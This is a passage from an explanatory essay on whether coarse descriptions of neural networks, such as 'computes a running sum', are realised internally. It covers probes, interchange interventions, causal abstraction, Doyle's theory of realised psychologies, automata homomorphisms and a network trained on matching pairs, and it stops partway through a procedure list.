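# Whether coarse behavioural descriptions of neural networks are realised by their internal computations

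## Describing a network's behaviour and intervening on its insides

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, and the training procedure sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that people therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. People describe what it learned afterwards, usually in coarse terms that leave out nearly all the internal detail, such as that the network adds numbers, compares two pairs of shapes, or believes that Paris is in France. A coarse description can be true in a weak sense, if the network's outputs match what it predicts, or in a stronger sense, if something inside the network plays the role it describes. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of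 networks' internal workings, is largely an attempt to establish claims of the stronger kind.

Two machines that add three digits can behave identically but compute the total differently. A lookup machine stores a list of a thousand entries, from 0, 0, 0 to 9, 9, 9, with the total beside each. Given 1, 2, 3, it finds that entry and prints 6. A running-sum machine adds the first two digits, keeps the result, and then adds the third, so it computes 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 3 = 6. The machines agree on all thousand inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But "it computes a running sum" describes the internal computation of only the second machine, because the lookup machine never holds a 3 that stands for 1 + 2.

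The difference hardly matters for adding machines. But nobody can test a language model on every input, and what it will do on untested inputs depends on how it produced the answers already seen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives an example. Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a reader can follow a character's false belief. Ullman then made small changes to the stories, which still required the same inference, and the model did markedly worse. Either memorised stories or a fragile version of the real ability would explain that pattern, and more scores of the same kind won't show which is correct.

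### A network written as a causal model

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting numbers are the network's activations. Once training ends, only the activations change from one input to the next. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes a long list of activations for each token at every layer.

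Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to write out in full. It takes three digits x, y and z and has three units in its middle layer:

- h₁ = x + y
- h₂ = x + y + z
- h₃ = z

The output unit gives these the weights 0, 1 and 0, so the output is h₂. We call this the one-step network. Changing the output weights to 1, 0 and 1 produces a different network, which we call the two-step network, whose output is h₁ + h₃. Both networks add three digits perfectly, and their middle layers contain the same numbers on any input.

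Those equations form a causal model, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Any layered network of this kind fits the definition, with one variable per activation and rules given by the weights. So does the running-sum algorithm, which has inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable S = x + y, and an output S + z. Because the network and the algorithm are both causal models, they can be compared mathematically.

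A causal model also determines what happens under an intervention, which overrides one variable's rule and holds that variable at a chosen value. Upstream variables don't change, and downstream variables are computed from the new value by their usual rules. If we hold S at 9 and z is 3, the output is 12, whatever x and y are.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have, in a sense, a complete causal account of any network they can run, but it consists of weights and activations that people can't read. The useful question is whether a much smaller causal model is faithful to the network. They call this relation causal abstraction, and it requires the smaller model to match the network under corresponding interventions as well as in ordinary runs.

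### What a probe shows

The older way of looking inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019. Researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer, and very often they could.

A probe for x + y on h₁ in the one-step network would score perfectly without any training, because the unit holds x + y for every input. But h₁ has an output weight of zero, so the network makes no use of this running sum. It still answers 6 to 1, 2, 3 whatever value h₁ is set to. The one-step and two-step networks have identical middle layers, so every probe of that layer must give the same result on both. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough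 apparatus could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Like this contrived network, trained networks carry a lot of information that doesn't affect their output. In the same 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer (the architecture behind current language models), to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They then probed it for the logical relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tried, but by intervening, the researchers found only a few locations where the information affected the answer.

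*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that distinguishes true from false using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, and splits it into the separate features it responds to. Deleting features that matter both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Deleting the same number of features that matter only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for features chosen at random. The probe was therefore responding partly to features that drive the model's output and partly to features that have little effect on it.

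Probes can also fail at locations that affect a network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recover the count with high accuracy from the tokens that cover the objects, but altering those tokens does not change the prediction. In the middle layers, altering the object tokens changes the prediction even though probes recover little about the count there, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a location is unused.

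A successful probe may also be detecting something other than the property it was meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present. Words correlate with their categories, so the score looks the same either way.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal value by changing that value and letting the rest of the computation run. The crudest way is to set some activations to zero and see which behaviours fail. An interchange intervention is more exact because it replaces the value with the one the network computes on a different input. The input being processed is called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement is called the source.

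An example from the 2021 paper illustrates the running-sum algorithm, with 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input.

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the running sum, 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on the base. The running sum comes out as 1 + 2 = 3.
3. Replace that 3 with the 9, leave the third digit alone, and finish the run: 9 + 3 = 12.

The base problem totals 6 and the source problem totals 15, so 12 is the correct answer to neither. The prediction of 12 is worth testing because there is no particular reason to expect that output from a machine without a running sum.

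Making the same swap in the two-step network changes h₁ from 3 to 9 and leaves h₃ at 3, and the output is 12, as predicted. In the one-step network, the swap also changes h₁ from 3 to 9, but the output is still 6. The swap therefore distinguishes two networks that no probe of the middle layer could tell apart. The only thing to swap inside the lookup machine is the entry it has found, and swapping that gives 15.

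In language models, this procedure is often called activation patching. Millière and Buckner describe a version in which the base is "The capital of Germany is" and the source is "The capital of France is". If copying one component's activations from the France run into the Germany run makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information that bears on the answer. Copying an entire layer would also produce "Paris", so the result is evidence that the component matters but reveals little about which algorithm it belongs to. The adding example gives stronger evidence because the algorithm predicts an answer, 12, that neither run would have given by itself.

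*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats using only values from a real run as the more natural choice for neural networks. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give a reason in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. When an activation comes from a known input, the input and the algorithm together determine what it should represent. An h₁ of 57.3 does not correspond to any sum of two digits, so the algorithm makes no prediction about it.

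Making the swap requires knowing where the network stores the running sum. In the toy network, one unit holds only that sum. In trained networks, it is typically spread over many units that also encode other information, so researchers often have to learn an alignment map, a re-description of the activations, before they can swap the sum separately.

### Scoring the swaps

A single success could be luck. The full hypothesis is that the network and the algorithm agree for every base and every source, which for three digits means a thousand times a thousand, or a million, ordered pairs. Trained networks rarely manage a clean sweep, so researchers report a fraction. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, L for the location in the network that supposedly holds the variable S, and D for the set of base–source pairs (b, s). Interchange-intervention accuracy is then

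$$\frac{\text{number of pairs in } D \text{ with } N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)}{\text{number of pairs in } D}$$

where the subscript means "with this part taken from the run on s". If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure collapses into ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in their 2025 theory paper. The definition is still in use: *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, scores its hypotheses in the same way.

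Here are five invented swaps at h₁. The last column belongs to an imaginary trained network that mostly follows the algorithm.

| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | Two-step network | One-step network | Imaginary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 5 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
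| 3, 0, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 2, 4, 9 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two-step network scores 5/5, or 100%, and the imaginary one 4/5, or 80%. The one-step network scores 2/5, or 40%, even though h₁ does nothing in it. It succeeds on the last two rows because base and source have the same running sum there, so the algorithm predicts no change and swapping h₁ causes none. Geiger and colleagues (2021) call a pair "impactful" when the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output. On the three impactful pairs, the one-step network scores 0/3 and the imaginary network 2/3.

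An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what an idle location would score, and that baseline depends on the task. When digits are drawn at random, two running sums coincide about 6.7% of the time, so the baseline is low. If a task has only two possible answers and the algorithm predicts a flip in half the swaps, an idle location scores 50%.

Pîslar and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on a real language model. They trained the twelve-layer GPT-2 small until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They then tested, layer by layer, whether some part of the activations played the role of a single number, a sum of two, or the total. Up to about layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, the scores for every partial sum were middling. The sum of the first two numbers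 scored better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has the first number available, but not the third, when it processes the second. The description "it computes a running sum" is therefore partly right about this network, for some inputs and in some layers.

The hypothesis that a layer holds the whole total scored perfectly at every layer, but it makes no claim about intermediate steps, so there is almost nothing it could get wrong. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They also ask whether a 70% score means that an algorithm is mostly right or that it could be a completely misleading account of the network. Their remedy is to let different algorithms cover different inputs. On a second task, in Boolean logic, single hypotheses held perfectly on half the inputs or fewer, and a combination of two held perfectly on 75%. Combining algorithms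 makes the description more accurate but also messier, and past some point it is no longer coarse.

The lookup machine can get a perfect score without doing any addition. Suppose someone rearranges its list as a book of a hundred pages, one for each pair of first two digits, with ten totals on every page. Turning the book from page 1, 2 to page 4, 5 during a run on 1, 2, 3 makes it give 12, the sum of 4, 5 and 3. If every page whose two digits total 9 counts as "the running sum is 9", and likewise for the other totals, the book passes all million swaps and so implements the running-sum algorithm by the definition of causal abstraction. Some readers will accept that, and others will think the definition leaves something out. The philosopher Ned Block raised the same suspicion about lookup tables that imitate intelligent conversation. Any claim that a network computes a running sum, compares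 two pairs or believes a fact therefore raises two separate questions, whether the network passes the test and what passing shows.

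## What it means for one psychology to be realised by another

A theory of the human mind faces the same difficulty as a coarse description of a network. It leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another, yet it is supposed to be true of what happens inside each person as well as what each person does. In *The Foundations of Psychology*, a Carnegie Mellon University technical report, the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1982) tried to say what that would require. He later revised the report as an essay of the same title (Doyle, 1991).

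### Minds as narrowly realised theories

Doyle uses the word "psychology" for a theory, a precise specification of how a mind might be organised. A system realises a psychology if it is a model of the theory in the logician's sense, meaning that the system's parts and their relations make the theory's statements true. He calls the study of all such theories rational psychology, after rational mechanics. (The 1982 report just calls it cognitive science.)

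Doyle then defines minds as narrowly realised psychologies. A realisation is narrow if the theory's terms refer only to the system's own internal structures, not to whether those structures match the world. One of his examples is a soda machine that charges ten cents and has two states, S0 for no credit and S5 for five cents of credit.

| State | Coin | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | nickel | nothing | S5 |
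| S0 | dime | soda | S0 |
| S5 | nickel | soda | S0 |
| S5 | dime | soda and a nickel | S0 |

Read literally, this theory is not narrow, because it refers to sodas. The machine only sends a signal to the dispenser. If the rack is empty, no soda falls, and the machine does not detect this. Reading "soda" as "signal to the dispenser" makes the realisation narrow without changing the table.

The same distinction applies to beliefs. Under one of Doyle's rules, an agent A who desires an outcome p and thinks a method M would bring p about will normally want to carry out M. This rule concerns only what is inside A. If it instead required that M *is* a method for achieving p, it would imply that A has a kind of omniscience.

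He gives two motives for the restriction. Philosophers wanted theories that predict behaviour, and facts about an agent's surroundings predict little unless they affect its internal state. Builders of artificial intelligence wanted programs that revise their own beliefs, and such a program can use only its current internal state. In a neural network, a narrow reading would confine a psychology to activations and the relations between them, so whether the network "believes that Paris is in France" could not depend on where Paris is.

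So far, realisation relates a theory to a thing, but Doyle also relates theories to each other. If humans typically realise a general psychology ψ, then a particular normal human realises some more detailed psychology ψ′, which, he writes, "will admit a homomorphism onto ψ". He also lists embeddability and compatibility as relations between theories, but defines none of the three.

Doyle's own argument makes it hard to say what ψ would look like. A narrow theory can't contain "A desires p", because p is an outsider's interpretation of A's state. It would have to refer to a sentence in whatever internal language A uses at that moment, so every agent would need a separate theory, and a new one whenever its language changed. Doyle suggests that a general theory might describe what a species has in common, with each agent's private language approximating that description, but he says he has no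 such theory to propose. A homomorphism from ψ′ onto ψ would map the private terms to the shared ones, so the claim about humans assumes a general theory that Doyle had not found.

### Mapping onto a machine and containing a copy of it

The formal definitions of homomorphism and embedding used here come from automata theory, the mathematics of machines that move between states. Reading them into Doyle is a reconstruction, but a fairly safe one, because his essay describes finite state machines in detail and accepts their states as the ingredients of a possible psychology. The algebra was also available to him, since *The Transformation Logics* (Ronca, 2023) cites books on it from 1968 and 1969.

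Doyle specifies a machine M by two functions. When M is in state s and receives input i, it emits the output F_M(s, i) and moves to the state G_M(s, i). Let N be a second machine with the same inputs and outputs. A homomorphism from M to N is a function h from M's states to N's states such that, for every s and i,

$$h(G_M(s,i)) = G_N(h(s),i) \quad\text{and}\quad F_M(s,i) = F_N(h(s),i)$$

Under the homomorphism, taking a step in M and then dropping the detail gives the same state as dropping the detail first and then taking the step in N. The homomorphism is *onto* N if every state of N corresponds to at least one state of M. An embedding is a homomorphism that never maps two different states to the same state. *Computing Embeddings and Isomorphisms of Finite Semigroups* (2016) uses the algebraic version of this definition and notes that an embedding leaves an exact copy of the smaller structure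 inside the larger. It treats searching for an embedding as a way to find out whether one computer can emulate another.

Suppose a real soda machine also counts its sales, from 0 to 99 and then back to 0. It has 200 states, one for each combination of credit and count. Dropping the count from each state gives a homomorphism onto Doyle's two-state machine, which fits his phrase about a more detailed version quite well. However, the real machine contains no copy of the two-state machine, because a dime at S0 leaves the two-state machine in the same state but always advances the real machine's counter.

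Neither relation implies the other, even for machines that only tick, with no coins and no outputs. Take a 4-cycle that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and a 2-cycle that alternates between "even" and "odd". Sending 0 and 2 to "even" and 1 and 3 to "odd" is a homomorphism onto the 2-cycle. But the 4-cycle contains no copy of the 2-cycle, because a copy would need a state that returns after two ticks, and every state of the 4-cycle takes four ticks to return.

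A machine can have five states in two separate loops, a → b → a and p → q → r → p. The loop of a and b is a copy of the 2-cycle, but no homomorphism maps the whole machine to the 2-cycle. If p maps to "even", then q must map to "odd" and r to "even", but p follows r, so p would also have to map to "odd".

Both results depend on matching one tick of one system to one tick of the other. If two ticks of the 4-cycle count as a single step, state 0 goes to 2 and state 2 goes back to 0, which is a 2-cycle. Anyone who claims that one system realises another therefore has to say what counts as a step as well as which states correspond.

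Doyle's claim about humans requires the homomorphism, which maps every state of the individual's psychology to a state of the general one. An individual who merely contained a copy of ψ could spend most of the time in states that ψ doesn't describe, as the five-state machine does when it cycles through p, q and r.

If one homomorphism maps a brain's states onto ψ′ and another maps ψ′ onto ψ, their composition is a homomorphism from the brain's states onto ψ. In that sense, the brain realises the general psychology ψ by realising the particular psychology ψ′.

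Egri-Nagy (2017), in *The Algebraic View of Computation*, stresses that the equation defining a homomorphism must hold for every combination of events. If it had to hold only for one recorded run, a carefully chosen encoding would let any physical system with enough states match any computation. He also points out that a homomorphism may discard any amount of detail, even mapping every state to a single one, so every machine that runs in steps maps onto the machine with one state. How much a homomorphism tells us therefore depends on how much structure the coarse machine has.

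A weaker relation covers both ticking examples. In *Finite Computational Structures and Implementations*, Egri-Nagy (2016) says that a large structure implements a small one if each element of the small one can be assigned one or more elements of the large one, with no overlaps, so that combining elements works the same way in both. Reversing the assignment gives a homomorphism from the part of the large structure it uses onto the small one. *From Relation to Emulation and Interpretation* (2024) describes the same reversal, in which an emulation yields an interpretation "for free". If we apply the definition to states, the 4-cycle implements the 2-cycle using all four of its states, and the five-state machine implements it using two of its five.

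All of this assumes that both sides of the equation are fully specified. If ψ is only loosely defined, there is no equation to check yet. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, observe that chess is fully specified but most psychological constructs are not. "Executive function", for example, is vague enough that a system could realise it in a way nobody anticipated, and psychologists might then revise the construct.

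### What interventions add

Suppose the soda machine stores its credit in the position of a gear, and a lamp on the back panel lights whenever the gear is at the five-cent position. Nothing in the machine responds to the lamp, so, like the running sum in the one-step network, it has no effect on the output. Even so, the theory that the lamp stores the credit fits every ordinary run.

The theory fails if someone switches the lamp on by hand while the gear stands at zero. It predicts that a nickel will then release a soda, but the machine does nothing. The map given by the lamp is a homomorphism on the states that the machine reaches by itself, but not on the other states, which an intervention can produce.

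Causal abstraction builds this into its central equation. For a causal model 𝓜, write Run(𝓜) for the values that all its variables take when it runs, and 𝓜ᵢ for the model after an intervention i. Let 𝓛 be the detailed model and 𝓗 the coarse one. As Geiger and colleagues state it, an exact transformation is a pair of maps. The map τ takes states of 𝓛 to states of 𝓗, and ω takes interventions on 𝓛 to interventions on 𝓗. Both must be surjective, so that nothing in 𝓗 lacks a counterpart, and both may be partial, so that some things in 𝓛 do. Leaving aside a technical condition on ω, the requirement is that

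$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i to which ω applies. Intervening on the detailed model, running it and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the coarse model.

For a run of two coins that starts with no credit, the coarse model has four variables: the first coin, the credit it leaves, the second coin and the response to the second coin. The detailed model has the gear and the lamp in place of the credit. Suppose τ takes the credit from the state of the lamp. For a dime followed by a nickel, with no intervention, both sides of the equation are (dime, 0, nickel, nothing). Now suppose i switches the lamp on, and ω maps that to setting the credit to five cents. The left-hand side is then (dime, 5, nickel, nothing) and the right-hand side is (dime, 5, nickel, signal),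 so the equation fails. If τ instead takes the credit from the state of the gear, and i turns the gear, both sides are (dime, 5, nickel, signal).

The definition still leaves a loophole, because the person making the claim also chooses ω. A defender of the lamp theory could decide that "set the credit to five cents" corresponds to turning the gear. The lamp lights up when the gear turns, so τ maps the lit lamp to five cents, the machine sends its signal, and the equation holds. The lamp theory passes because the test never changes the lamp independently of the gear.

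### Constructive abstraction

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out Beckers and Halpern's definitions, which close the loophole by deriving ω from τ. An intervention on the network corresponds to an intervention on the algorithm only if τ translates the set of states the first leaves open into the set the second leaves open. Switching the lamp on leaves open every detailed state with a lit lamp, and under the lamp theory these translate to exactly the states with five cents of credit. The lamp theory is therefore tested by what happens when the lamp is switched on. The set of states left open by turning the gear includes some with the lamp on and some with it off, so turning the gear no longer counts as setting the credit.

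That still allows τ to make every variable of the algorithm depend on every unit of the network. Constructive abstraction rules this out. It requires a partition of the network's units into one group for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftovers. Each variable's value depends only on its own group, and intervening on the variable means intervening on that group. In the soda machine, the gear is the credit's group and the lamp is a leftover.

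Geiger and colleagues give an example with a small hand-built network. The algorithm takes four items, checks whether the first two are the same and whether the last two are, and then compares the two results. The network has two units for the first pair. One holds the first item minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative values set to zero. Both units are zero if the items are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. So the variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to these two units together, and is true when both are zero. A later layer of four units corresponds to no variable in the algorithm. In total, the algorithm's seven variables summarise the network's thirteen.

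A constructive abstraction is thus much like a homomorphism, in that it discards detail consistently. But a homomorphism requires agreement from one state to the next, while a constructive abstraction requires agreement over whole runs and also specifies which parts of the system carry which variables.

### Alignment maps

Few trained networks come divided into such convenient groups. Suppose a network adds three digits by way of the running sum S = x + y, but its middle layer has just two units:

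- u = S + 2z
- v = 2S + z

The network's output is (u + v)/3, which equals S + z, so it adds correctly even though neither unit holds the running sum. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, the running-sum algorithm predicts that putting the source's running sum into the base will give 9 + 3 = 12. Both u and v are 9 on the base, while on the source u is 21 and v is 24. Replacing only the base's u with the source's gives (21 + 9)/3 = 10, and replacing only v gives (9 + 24)/3 = 11. Replacing both gives 15, the source's total.

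The running sum S is still there, as (2v − u)/3, and the third digit z is (2u − v)/3. Describing the layer by S and z loses no information, since S and z determine u and v. In this description, the swap takes three steps.

1. Convert the base activations from (9, 9) to S = 3, z = 3.
2. Replace S with the source's value, 9, and leave z alone.
3. Convert S = 9, z = 3 back to activations, which gives u = 15 and v = 21, and let the network finish.

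The output is (15 + 21)/3 = 12, as predicted.

The formulas that turn u and v into S and z are an alignment map. Sutter and colleagues define an alignment map φ as a bijection (an invertible function) that acts on each layer's activations separately, which preserves the order in which the network computes, and returns the same number of new variables. The algorithm is a *distributed* abstraction of the network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network as re-described by φ. Because φ is invertible, only the constructive abstraction can discard information.

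In the example, the map could be worked out by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning such a map. Earlier methods tried assignments of units to variables one at a time. Distributed alignment search adjusts the map gradually by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks, and lets the same unit contribute to several variables.

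Researchers disagree about which alignment maps to allow. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues leave the choice open and define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They illustrate the problem with a second circuit for the four-item task. This circuit checks whether the first pair matches, but it has no variable for whether the second pair does, and it computes the final answer directly from all four items. Because the final answer is whether the two verdicts agree, an invertible map can combine it with the first verdict to recover the second. Under that map, the second circuit is the same as the circuit that checks each pair and compares the verdicts.

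The interventions become odd, however. Overriding the verdict on the first pair now means fixing one variable and giving another a new rule, so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit does not really check the second pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that it implements the algorithm, and think the objection is about whether the description explains anything. If the maps are unrestricted, the definition is open to an old worry in philosophy, that everything implements every computation.

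### Partial maps and subsystems

The maps in an exact transformation may be partial. In the five-state machine, for example, a map defined on a and b but not on p, q and r is a homomorphism from part of the machine onto the 2-cycle. Similarly, a partial τ is defined only on the network states that correspond to states of the algorithm.

In a less obvious case, we put both the gear and the lamp in the credit's group, read the credit off them when they agree, and leave it undefined when they don't. Intervening on the credit now means setting both together, and every prediction is correct. The two states in which the gear and lamp agree form a subsystem, because no sequence of coins takes the machine out of them. Reading off the credit is a homomorphism from that subsystem onto Doyle's two-state machine. The lamp still has no effect on the machine's behaviour, so a successful match does not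 mean that every unit in a group affects it.

The resemblance is not exact, because the domain of a homomorphism from a subsystem must be closed under the machine's own steps, whereas the domain of τ must contain the results of the interventions under test, including results the network would never produce. The gap is narrower for constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues note that its maps necessarily cover every value that arises from a real input. The maps are therefore always defined for interchange interventions, though they can be undefined for activations that no input produces.

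This makes the test weaker than Doyle's claim about humans. A network can partially match the algorithm by following it on the inputs examined, even if it does something quite different on other inputs. A homomorphism from an individual's whole psychology would rule that out.

### The common rule in category theory

Homomorphisms and exact transformations both require that translating and then running gives the same result as running and then translating. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine, has a general form of this condition, called a natural transformation. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses natural transformations to define causal abstraction, with one condition to check for each variable of the coarse model.

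In 2026, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* extended the idea to what it calls queries, the questions one puts to a model, such as "what is the output if this variable is overridden?" For a coarse query Q_H and the matching detailed query Q_L, the rule is

$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau$$

where the circle means "after", so that the right-hand side translates first and then applies Q_H. Exact transformations, constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and abstraction through an alignment map all come out as special cases. The 2025 definition, after a correction, is another.

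Researchers usually start with a concrete change to the detailed system, such as turning the gear to five cents, and ask which coarse change it amounts to. They can also work in the other direction, starting with a coarse change, such as overriding the credit, and asking which parts of the detailed system to override. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* argues that this second direction is the more fundamental for many of the standard definitions. It also fits how researchers test a coarse description, since they start with a hypothesis and then look for where the system realises it.

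The paper also introduces a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Ordinary constructive abstraction requires only that the answers to queries agree, while mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule of the coarse model to correspond to its own piece of the detailed one. The book of sums with a page for every pair of first digits would still qualify, because choosing the page corresponds to the first addition and reading the entry corresponds to the second. How often real cases satisfy the stricter relation is an open question. The framework also extends to quantum circuits, where the coarse model is an ordinary causal one.

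### Possible minds everywhere

These definitions specify when a system satisfies a coarse description, but neither they nor Doyle's definition of a mind limits what the description can be about. Near the end of the essay, Doyle admits that any object counts as a possible mind when paired with an accurate description of its insides. His examples are the universe with the laws of physics, the US economy with a correct economic theory, Hamlet with a correct analysis of him, and the natural numbers with Peano's axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. Rational psychology would then include physics, theology and sociology, a kind of "intellectual imperialism" that he says he finds distasteful.

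Doyle's admission is narrower than the worry that everything implements every computation. It commits him to saying that a rock realises some psychology, namely a true and uninteresting theory of rocks, but not that the rock realises a person's psychology.

One of his three replies is that the breadth does no harm, because the point of the science is to draw distinctions, and anyone who took it up would start by separating economies from people. This seems right, but it means that we learn almost nothing about a system from being told it is a possible mind, and that the only interesting question is *which* psychology it realises.

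He also argues that the field must be this broad to cover both trivial minds, such as the soda machine's, and minds that physics might allow but no computer could run. A science has to include bizarre cases to explain what makes them bizarre, much as group theory includes its "monster" groups. This will persuade readers who already wanted so broad a field, but someone who thinks a soda machine has no mind will see it as a reason to narrow the definition.

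Doyle's last reply is that the definition is right in a way that isn't obvious. All possible minds must together include all possible mental structures, and Doyle suggests that the structures of physics, computer programs and the constitutions of governments are ideas in people's minds. This is the weakest of the three replies. The definition requires the US constitution itself to be a mind, and that doesn't follow from a person having the constitution in mind.

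## A network trained to judge whether two pairs match

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack described a task of judging whether the relation within one pair of objects is the same as the relation within another. The answer is "yes" for two triangles beside two squares, because both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a triangle and a square beside a star and a circle, because neither pair matches. It is "no" for two triangles beside a star and a circle. Researchers call this task hierarchical equality, since the answer depends on whether two judgements of equality are themselves equal. Memorising the shapes does not help, because any shape can appear in a matching pair or a mixed one.

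Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought in children and animals. In the usual version, the participant sees one pair, say two diamonds, and then chooses between a matching pair of faces and a mixed pair. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard's summary, humans and chimpanzees have succeeded, but pigeons and the other primates tested have not. Children as young as two can do it, though like chimpanzees they need some symbolic help, such as language. Many more species, even bees, can judge whether a single pair matches.

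Ordinary neural networks can learn to judge whether two pairs match, and they answer correctly for objects that were not in their training data. Some psychologists had argued that the task requires a mind that works with symbols, and critics of neural networks had doubted that a network could apply the skill to new objects. Correct answers alone don't show whether the networks learned the method those psychologists had in mind.

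### Three gates and thirteen numbers

The proposed method is a circuit of three gates. Each gate compares two inputs and returns 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. For items A₁ to A₄:

- B₁ = (A₁ same as A₂)
- B₂ = (A₃ same as A₄)
- C = (B₁ same as B₂)

The answer is "yes" when C is 1. Let each item be 0 or 1, and take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base input. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is "no". The source input 0, 1, 0, 0 has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so its answer is also "no". If we put the source's B₁ into the base run, B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and the answer becomes "yes", which neither input gives by itself.

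The hand-built network with thirteen variables passes this test, and the arithmetic is short. The units that hold its two verdicts are:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference in the first pair, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference in the second. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

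$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q\big)$$

and the network answers "yes" when y is zero. Swapping B₁ means swapping h₁ and h₂ together.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's h₁ and h₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

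The minus signs matter. With +0.99, two mixed pairs would give y = 1.98 and a wrong "no". For items that are only ever 0 or 1, the last two weights could just as well be zero. They are needed when differences vary in size. If p is 1 and q is 3, both pairs differ and the answer should be "yes", but |p − q| is 2, and only the correction of −3.96 brings y down to zero. (Even so, the network gives a wrong "no" if one difference is more than 199 times the other.)

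In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the same formula, including the minus signs, for a larger network. Its inputs are drawn from three shapes, each coded as two arbitrary numbers. They checked by computer that the network matches the circuit under every swap, including all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one source for each verdict.

### Searching for the circuit in a trained network

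A trained network may well mix its variables, like the adding network with units u and v. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how a rotation can separate them in a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, as if someone had plotted them on graph paper and then turned the paper:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, with 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we replace the base's first input with the source's. Both inputs are then 1, so the algorithm predicts "yes". But replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, a "no", because h₁ mixes the two inputs. If we instead rotate (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Replacing x₁ and rotating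 forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "yes".

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies it as a "what-then-where" method, in which researchers choose an algorithm and then look for where the network might implement it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the trained network, choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables.
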